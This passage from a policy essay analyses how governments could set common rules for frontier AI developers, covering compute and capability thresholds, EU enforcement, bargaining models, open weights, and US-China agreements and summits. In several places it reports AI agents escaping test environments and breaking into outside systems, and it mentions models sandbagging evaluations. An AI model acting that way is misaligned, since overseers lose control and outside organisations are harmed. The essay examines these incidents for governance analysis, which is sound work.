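California, South Korea and the EU would cover different models even if they set the same training-compute threshold, because crossing it has a different legal effect in each. In California, training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make it a frontier model. In South Korea, exceeding 10^26 is only one of three conditions, so a model can exceed it and remain exempt. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can challenge that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold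 if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

California and South Korea might also count operations differently. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning and other material changes. South Korea's draft notice also counts data preprocessing, but lets a company leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to performance. BSA complains that the draft does not define this term. Suppose a model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and fine-tune, and another 2 × 10^25 to prepare its data. Its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 in South Korea, but it would stay below California's threshold of 10^26.

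A more serious problem is that fixed thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Suppose that each year they need only a third as much to match a given model. The imagined model took 2 × 10^26 operations, so a year later a rival could build an equally dangerous one with 6.7 × 10^25, outside the American and Korean laws. After three years, 7.4 × 10^24 would be enough, and the EU's presumption would no longer apply either. Legislators can lower the threshold each year, but then the law covers more and more harmless models and small companies.

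Even leading developers may already be training models below the compute threshold. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 does not require transparency reports for such models, and it encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents involving them.

Regulators may also find it hard to tell which models meet a threshold. In September 2025, four months before South Korea's law took effect, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world was thought to meet the law's 10^26 threshold. Regulators could have been preparing to supervise a category with no models in it, and they had little means of checking.

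A threshold based on training also doesn't account for capability that a company adds afterwards by letting the finished model work longer on each problem or by giving it better tools.

Legislators expect the compute threshold to become outdated. California must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider the thresholds in international standards when it does. In South Korea, a working group is expected to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, which is one reason BSA wants the ministry to postpone its notice. A common threshold would be harder to update than a national one, because every member would have to agree to the change.

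### Capability as the trigger

The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The American executive order takes this approach, which would cover a dangerous model however little a company spent training it.

Capability tests leave companies uncertain about whether the law will apply to them. A model must exist before anyone can test it, so a company may find out only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the danger also arises before testing is complete, as when OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems during the company's tests.

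Tests can also be too noisy for a legal limit. In the first section's invented trial, the model raised the novices' success rate from 10 in 100 to 25 in 100. The standard error of that 15-point increase is

√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 points. The true increase could therefore easily be anything from 5 to 25 points. If it really is 15 and the legal limit is 10, about one such trial in six will come out below the limit by chance. Two honest laboratories in different countries could test the same model in the same way and reach opposite verdicts. To get the uncertainty down to 3 points either way, they would need about 1,200 people in each group.

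A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, so a pass shows only that these testers found no danger. The testers may not know how to get the best out of the model, or the model may hold back. ICT4Peace lists holding back, or "sandbagging", among the early signs of loss of control that researchers have already seen.

Relative tests have a different problem, because whether a model is covered depends on what other models can do. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, and GCSP suggests also requiring that a model's capabilities be "well beyond the prior state of the art". Under that wording, the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would be covered, but the tenth might not be, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. An absolute limit, such as a fixed level of help with a weapon, avoids this problem.

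Secrecy makes the American version particularly hard to share. Publishing a test of hacking skill helps developers train for it and may help attackers, so the NSA has reason to classify its benchmark. But Brazil cannot adopt a limit it is not allowed to read, and a Chinese developer could not show that its model was below the limit.

The two kinds of trigger work better together. A low threshold for compute, revenue or research spending could determine which companies have to test their models, and the results could determine what else they have to do. The threshold would cover some harmless models, but their developers would only have to run a round of tests. States would still have to agree on the tests, which is the hard part, though they could start with a shared list of capabilities and set the passing scores later.

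### Standards bodies and safety institutes

Much of that work falls to technical bodies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. If ISO and the IEC published a good method for measuring how much an AI system helps someone build biological weapons, developers would have to explain what use they made of it, and neither law would need amending. In the EU, companies can rely on the code of practice until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard to replace it.

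ISO/IEC 42001, the standards bodies' best-known AI standard, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks, with policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so two certified companies could make opposite decisions about releasing the same model. Standards of this kind are still useful because they let companies use the same paperwork in different countries. For example, BSA asks South Korea to accept incident procedures based on ISO/IEC 27035, an existing standard for security incidents. This seems reasonable as long as the company still reports what happened.

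Consensus standards can also take up to three years to write, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, can move faster. They can try a test on a real model, publish what went wrong and revise the test. South Korea's act provides for both such an institute and the standardisation of AI technology (Articles 12 and 14, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). If institutes in several countries ran the same trial and pooled their volunteers, they would reduce the sampling error that no single laboratory can easily afford to remove.

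Most institutes cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. In the United States, the June order made the NSA, an intelligence agency, responsible for the decisive benchmark and gave NIST, the federal standards institute, only a consulting role. That choice makes sense for protecting secrets, but other countries' institutes will find it harder to exchange findings with the NSA than with NIST.

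### Europe's rules and American companies

For now, the EU is the only jurisdiction with both a demanding law for frontier models and large penalties, and nearly all the companies it would penalise are foreign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a company for obstructing an evaluation or for breaching the company's duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, but the Act applies to it anyway.

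The intrusions of 2026 were the Commission's first serious test, and in early December it had not yet decided whether to open formal investigations.

The lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers the intrusions, largely because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The intrusions began in tests or internal work, which the exemption covers if read literally.

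The Commission can reasonably answer that the exemption exists so that researchers can work without a regulator's permission, and that an agent that gets into another organisation's systems is acting outside the laboratory. Signatories of the code also commit to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. And the exemption is harder to invoke for a model that customers already use. But a company can reply that an accident does not put a model on the market, and a court may have to decide. California's law explicitly covers internal use, but its threshold for reporting incidents is too high to include these ones.

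Even after a clear victory, the Commission could not close a test environment in California or seize a server there. It can keep a model out of the EU, and the size of the European market gives that threat some force. It depends on documents the company supplies for evidence about what happened inside the company, as Australia did, but it can impose fines if those documents are false or incomplete.

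The European Commission also has to consider how the company's own government will respond. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. If a fine on OpenAI started a trade dispute, other states would learn that enforcing rules on another country's developers is expensive, even with a law as strong as the EU's. If the US government accepted the fine, that would be a better sign for cross-border enforcement, particularly if American regulators used the Commission's findings in their own cases.

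## Who writes the standard and who pays for it

Even if every state wants a common standard for AI developers, each may want that standard to be its own. The state that wrote the standard has little to change, while the others have to change their laws and their companies' practices. Premise 4 can therefore fail even if no state opposes having a common standard.

### Two states and two standards

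Suppose State A and State B have different methods for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A common method would benefit both, because companies would test once and each state could use the other's results. But the state that gives up its method would have to retrain its testers. To use invented numbers, adopting A's method as the common standard is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, adopting B's is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and having no common standard is worth 0 to both.

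| | State B uses A's standard | State B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| State A uses A's standard | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State A uses B's standard | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both states use A's standard, B's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it returned to its own, so the agreement lasts without penalties, unlike one in a prisoner's dilemma. Reaching the agreement is the hard part because, unlike in an assurance problem, the states prefer different outcomes, and each may hold out for the payoff of 3 it would get if both used its standard.

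Suppose each state insists on its own standard with probability p. If B gives way, it scores 1 when A insists, for an average of p. If B insists, it scores 3 when A gives way, for an average of 3(1 − p). The two averages are equal when p is 3/4, and neither state can then gain by insisting more or less often. But they fail to agree 5 times in 8 and average only 0.75 each, less than the 1 that either would get by accepting the other's standard at the start.

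State A can compensate state B for accepting A's standard. If A gives B 1 point, both end up with 2. The states can also trade across subjects, using A's standard for one rule and B's for another, so each scores 4 in total. In AI, the compensation might be access to a model or help with testing it.

Bargaining power changes the result. Suppose A scores 2 without any common standard, perhaps because it can already control the leading developers. B's standard is worth only 1 to A, so A will reject it. B must then choose between A's standard and no common standard, and it takes A's.

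### Krasner on power

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that power decides disputes of this kind. Much research on international cooperation had asked how states escape outcomes that are bad for everyone. Krasner found that states in global communications mostly disagreed about which of several good outcomes to choose. These outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses.

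According to Krasner, a powerful state can influence the choice by deciding who takes part, setting the rules of the bargaining (such as who moves first), or changing the payoffs with threats or rewards.

Krasner compared several technologies and found that states never agreed on common rules for radio broadcasting across borders or for remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). In both cases, power was uneven and states did not share basic principles. A state with a satellite could photograph another country without its permission. States did create rules for allocating radio frequencies, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and even a strong state needed others to cooperate. Those rules changed as the balance of power shifted.

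The United States can withhold an American company's AI model from foreigners without anyone's consent, as it did in June 2026. But it needs an international agreement to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, much as it does for radio frequencies.

### Drezner's four outcomes

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) can help predict what kind of standard will result. In Drezner's summary for Cato Unbound (2007), governments with large markets write the world's rules, and global rules are effective only if these great powers agree. Whether they agree depends largely on adjustment costs, the costs of changing existing rules and business practices. Four outcomes are possible.

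| | Great powers and other states mostly agree | Great powers and other states disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree with each other | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| Great powers disagree with each other | Rival standards | Sham standards |

The internet's technical rules are close to the harmonised case. The United States and the EU gained a lot from coordination and had little to change, so they were content to let private bodies manage the system. In finance, both wanted stricter rules after the crises of the 1990s, but the changes were expensive for developing countries, so the two powers worked through a small club, the Financial Stability Forum. The United States and the EU disagreed over genetically modified crops, and other countries split between their rival rules.

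In Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala describes sham standards as so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect.

Ann Florini objected in a 2007 Cato Unbound reply that Drezner badly overstates what great powers can do and neglects everyone else. The objection partly applies to AI, because a few companies have much of the expertise and can decide what to release. Drezner's model also needs China as a third great power. It is still useful for comparing rules, since the same governments may agree on one and disagree on another.

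### Testing for help with biological weapons

No great power gains if a terrorist can get a virus recipe from a chatbot, and smaller states have much the same interest in preventing a pandemic. Adjustment costs are also fairly low, because many leading developers already test their models for this risk, and a few weeks of testing reduces a lead over competitors only slightly. Drezner's typology therefore predicts a harmonised standard.

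The standard could easily end up controlled by a small group of states if those with leading laboratories keep the test secret, as the NSA does with its cyber benchmark, and ask everyone else to trust the results.

Agreeing on the test would also not settle what happens when a model fails. In the first section's invented trial, the model raised the number of successful novices from 10 in 100 to 25 in 100. Suppose a filter on dangerous questions brings this down to 12, and the legal limit is an increase of 10 points. A company that sells access through its own servers can keep the filter on and pass with an increase of 2. A company that publishes the weights cannot count on the filter, because users can remove it. Under the same rule, its model fails with an increase of 15, and the company has to change how it does business.

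### The dispute over open-weight models

China has invested heavily in open-weight models. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, an official promised that China would provide open-source, high-performance models to the world (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI integration, wider use will empower industries*, 2026). President Xi Jinping also called for open source and sharing there (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026).

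These models are popular partly because they are cheap. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East reports that DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 at about one-seventh the price of Claude Opus 4.7. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled more than 45% of the text that month, up from under 2% in October 2024. These figures cover only OpenRouter's customers.

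A strict limit on open weights would be expensive for Chinese developers and for the countries that use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, would lose much less and might gain customers. Both companies may have sincere safety reasons for supporting a limit, but Chinese officials would almost certainly notice the commercial benefit.

The American government's position is less clear. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recognised the benefits of open models, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) urges the administration to keep supporting them. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to local languages and examine it for faults. The Stimson article cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind closed ones. On that estimate, an open model as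 capable as Claude Mythos Preview would appear by January 2027. The article concludes that governments should spend less effort on restricting access and more on repairing software.

This argument works well for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, since nobody can make people resistant to them in a few months. A delay of six to nine months could also be valuable if governments used it to secure hospitals and power grids. It may be sensible to leave most open models alone and restrict only those that fail a test for a danger that defenders cannot quickly fix.

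Drezner's typology predicts rival standards for a general limit on open weights. Each great power would promote the rule that suits its companies, and other states would pick one. If those states opposed both rules, the result would probably be a sham standard, such as a declaration in favour of "responsible" openness. Rival standards would do little about a dangerous open model, because anyone in the stricter bloc could download it from the other. They may be tolerable for crops, which a country can inspect at its border.

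China's interest may change as its models improve. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a meeting whose participants had noticed that commercial pressure was pushing Chinese companies towards staged releases. A Chinese developer that keeps its best model closed has less to lose from a limit on open models.

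### How a large market exports its rules

A government can sometimes spread its standard without negotiating. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the EU's influence on companies worldwide. It happens when a market is too large to abandon, its regulator can enforce strict rules, companies cannot avoid those rules by moving, and making separate versions of a product costs more than making one that follows the strictest rule.

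Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company earns $1 billion a year in the EU and spends $100 million to meet the EU's rules there. Extending the same safeguards to all its customers would cost another $20 million, while maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world would cost $50 million. The company saves $30 million by following the EU's rules everywhere, so a user in Jakarta gets the same safeguards as one in Paris.

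Some AI rules spread across borders more easily than others. If a company uses the same model weights everywhere, a safety test for the EU also provides information about the version it sells in Indonesia. But the company can report incidents to the EU without telling Indonesia, and it can apply some safeguards only to European accounts.

The company can also stay out of the EU market. If an EU rule would delay a release by three months and cost the company more than $1 billion by setting it back against competitors, the company would do better to launch elsewhere first. The EU's bargaining power depends on companies wanting its customers, and in the case of Mythos Preview, the customers wanted the product more than the company wanted their business. According to ORF Middle East, Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to the model, but at the time no company outside the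 United States had publicly joined the programme.

The developer's home government can also make enforcement too expensive, for example by imposing tariffs, as President Trump has threatened to do. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad.

The United States is also trying to spread its approach through its AI exports programme, which Helberg called the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative". A government that builds its public services on American models will probably find American testing methods and paperwork easiest to use, and the same could happen with Chinese models.

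### What states without leading developers want

Most governments have no frontier developer to protect, but the standard would still affect them. Yadav describes, for example, how India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat from Mythos Preview "unprecedented" at an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments operator on 23 April 2026. In May, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament that Singapore had no direct access to the model and should not assume it would always get early access to other models.

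Around the same time, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Access later grew, but foreign governments had seen that both a company and another state could delay their access.

The Swiss financial regulator FINMA warned that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a "systemic risk". The German request is broadly compatible with this warning, because a central bank can want the model for its own defenders without wanting everybody to have it. A standard could require developers to offer supervised scans of critical systems abroad while keeping the model on their own servers.

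States also want to learn how to test models. Brookings notes that in consultations for the UN's dialogue on AI governance, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A government without trained testers has to rely on others' assessments of a model, so it has reason to ask for training before promising to enforce a test. China has responded by offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

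Promises of access may not last. Drezner describes how poorer countries and campaigners won more freedom in 2001 to set aside patent rules for public health. The United States then took back part of that concession by signing bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. States that win access to AI models in a declaration could similarly lose it through contracts, export controls or separate deals. Brookings' participants noted that after the United States made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, many of the country's own AI partners were asking for reassurance.

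### The fear of entrenching a few companies

Safety rules also redistribute money between companies. Suppose a full set of tests costs $3 million. That is 0.015% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 6% for one that earns $50 million. The rule could hurt smaller competitors even if the larger company supports it entirely out of concern for safety.

China's premier, Li Qiang, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The Stimson article makes the related complaint from Washington that restrictions on access give more control to a few Silicon Valley companies and American agencies.

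One of its examples is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards detected requests that looked like distillation and passed them to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The safeguard could stop someone from copying dangerous abilities, but also stop a competitor from building a cheaper product. A standard that required it would serve both purposes, and other governments would have trouble separating them.

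Regulators could let small companies use cheap screening tests and require the full set only if the results are worrying. This would be better than exempting them from all testing, because a small company can publish a dangerous model. Governments could also pay for the laboratories, which would lower the cost for small developers and give officials experience of testing. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of making private products safe, but a levy on the largest developers could repay them.

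### The American and Chinese positions

The US government objects to international oversight of AI in principle. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and in China's new organisation. He argued that companies, not governments, had built the frontier of technology in America (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

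Landau was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. There, 35 governments including the United States signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes the criticism that the group is non-binding and centred on the United States, but considers it the best available way to advance American technological leadership.

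In September, American officials asked the G20 not to create any new bodies for governing AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The ministers' agreed statement covers six subjects, including "AI for standards and standards for AI", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The United States therefore accepts international work on standards, at least in a friendly forum.

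Later that month, Hallas reported that Germany, Canada and other countries wanted a global oversight body for AI, and that the United States had not joined them (*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the leading countries to share information about emerging safety risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

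The American position has reasonable arguments behind it. A global body could give a say over American products to a rival with leading developers and to states that have none, and it might move too slowly for the technology. The United States can also regulate its own companies without asking anyone. In the model, the United States is the state that scores 2 without a common standard. But all of these arguments are weaker against Guterres's request, because sharing safety information gives nobody else power over a release.

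China's official position favours international governance centred on the UN. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good". In July 2026, China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cyberspace. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presents this submission as a demand for equal sovereignty over AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

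In 2025, Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out. Drezner would call this forum-shopping, in which a powerful state takes an issue to the body that suits it best.

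WAICO had 37 members by August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 13 from Africa, including Kenya and South Africa, and none from Western Europe or North America. Participants at the Brookings meeting, however, thought few African states had joined.

WAICO's three priorities are building members' AI capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN, none of which sets rules for developers. Brookings' participants called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, which seems fair so far. Still, SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, thinks members with little technology of their own might adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

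The two governments could adopt the same bioweapons test without joining each other's organisations. Their national laboratories could publish matching methods, much as private bodies manage the internet's technical rules without a treaty.

Rivalry between the two groups could still hinder common standards. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, but in August the US State Department was preparing a letter asking the 35 signatories of the June declaration to choose a side. China replied that forcing countries to choose would serve nobody's interests. Countries that have to choose will probably take their testing methods from whoever supplies their models and chips. That would make rival standards more likely even for bioweapons tests, where the United States and China have little reason to disagree.

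## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have signed a series of texts on advanced AI since 2023. These signatures are better evidence of what a government will accept than ministers' speeches, which can praise AI safety without committing to anything. China has signed only texts that place minimal demands on private developers. The United States accepted more demanding texts until 2024, but has since largely limited itself to undemanding ones too.

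### From Hiroshima to the UN, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima process. The code asks companies to test their models, protect the models' weights, publish what the models can do and share information about incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, but does not audit them.

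Later that week, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and mentioned testing, but did not specify any tests.

Companies made a much more specific promise in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, agreed to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Each company chose its own thresholds, several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing them, and nobody had the power to penalise the companies.

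The Seoul summit also led to a network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A common standard will need a lot of joint testing like this. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

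The only binding treaty in the series comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, too few had done so.

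The convention is also weak on private companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state chooses between applying its obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore ratify it and place few new limits on its frontier developers.

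About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The statement was mostly about access to AI and its effects on society and the environment. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. The United Kingdom complained that the statement contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can set rules for developers.

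### New Delhi and Evian

India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, supported its declaration, probably because it required so little of them. The declaration promotes voluntary projects for sharing the benefits of AI and gives developers no specific duties. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. Leading companies separately promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to test them in more languages, measures that have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

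G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June, days after the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Paris Call, a later declaration, lists the AI meeting at Evian among the efforts that led to it. But the year's more demanding texts came only in the autumn, after the public had learned that AI agents were breaking into outside systems.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three demands:

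1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which include mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

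The 20 countries that signed are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

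Australia had already faced this danger when Anthony Albanese's name appeared on the statement. His office had learned of the Medicare breach two days earlier, and he made it public two days after the statement.

The signatories also come from both the American and Chinese camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which belong to the Chinese-led AI organisation WAICO, signed alongside close American allies such as Canada and Germany. This supports the second premise, that states, including those with no leading developer of their own, gain from rules on developers everywhere.

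Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign. Nearly all the companies the first demand applies to are in the United States or China. The countries making the demand could keep a model out of their own markets, but apart from the EU's members, they have few other ways to enforce it.

The statement also commits governments to less than its wording suggests. It directs its call for "mandatory" tests at companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and no signatory promises to pass a law that would do so. Governments ask each other only to "explore" the idea of the new institution.

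Two days later, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. Unlike the Call, the Council can in principle make decisions that all UN members have to carry out. It used this power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to regulate its AI developers. But the United States and China each have a veto, and the day before the meeting President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI.

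### The American-Chinese incident channel

The two governments with the most to lose from common rules reached a very limited agreement of their own that month.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had made no similar statement.

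By September the United States was making the proposals. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip controls out of the talks, although reopening them had been China's most consistent goal.

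The two governments announced the agreement at the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are almost identical. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", and the Chinese one calls it AI. The White House expected the next round "by November", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put it in November.

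It makes sense that these rivals started with incidents, because neither loses any of its lead by reporting them. The channel could also make progress a little harder to hide, but each side will choose what to report, and an accident report reveals little about how capable a model is.

Kratsios said the United States was committed to dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

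### What the channel leaves undefined

The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and there are other gaps. These would matter if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped a test environment and got into the patient records of a hospital in Shanghai.

The first problem is that a break-in at one hospital might not have to be reported. Bessent's original proposal covered national security events, and in November he spoke of "serious incidents", but the break-in might be neither. The United States and China could each decide for themselves what qualifies, and each would probably judge its own accidents more leniently than the other's.

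The American government might also not know about the break-in. If the break-in hurt no patients and did limited damage, California law would probably not require the company to report it. A channel between governments therefore depends on the reporting rules inside each country. This is perhaps the best argument for a common standard on incident reporting, since without one each government relies on what the other's companies decide to disclose.

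The announcements set no deadline for the US government to warn China, even if the company told US officials immediately. They also don't specify which offices would send and receive the warning, what it must contain, whether China could ask for the agent's logs, or whether China could pass the warning on to other hospitals. Other countries have no right to be told anything, so Indonesia would not be entitled to a warning even if the same agent had also broken into a hospital in Jakarta.

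Attacks by states are an even harder case. If the agent belonged to an American intelligence agency, the United States would be unlikely to report it. Nobody has said whether the channel covers such operations. According to CSIS, when Trump was asked in May whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, he said that he had and that Xi had talked about American attacks.

A fuller agreement on AI might resemble the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention covers accidents that release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. A country that has such an accident must notify the states at risk "forthwith" and tell them when and where it happened and what is known about the cause. An AI agreement would need similar terms.

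Leaving the channel loosely defined has advantages at the start. If China and the United States had tried to define an incident first, they might still be arguing about it, and they can use a loosely defined channel to warn each other about something nobody foresaw. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the vagueness becomes a problem the first time one government thinks the other should have used the channel and didn't.

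### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have gone beyond the September agreement, because a standard could require private developers to test their models before release.

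The published results were more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article describes no mechanism for this and doesn't mention tests or the channel. Bessent's main news afterwards, as AsiaOne reported, was the agreement about humans in military decisions, which doesn't apply to private developers. The two governments may have made progress in private, but they had published neither a definition of an incident nor a testing method.

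On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed AI regulation, but reports differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) describes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation. The difference matters for common standards because he could still accept a strict American law that happened to match Europe's if he opposes only globalist regulation, but not if he opposes all robust regulation.

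Trump and Xi will probably next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chips.

### The Paris Call

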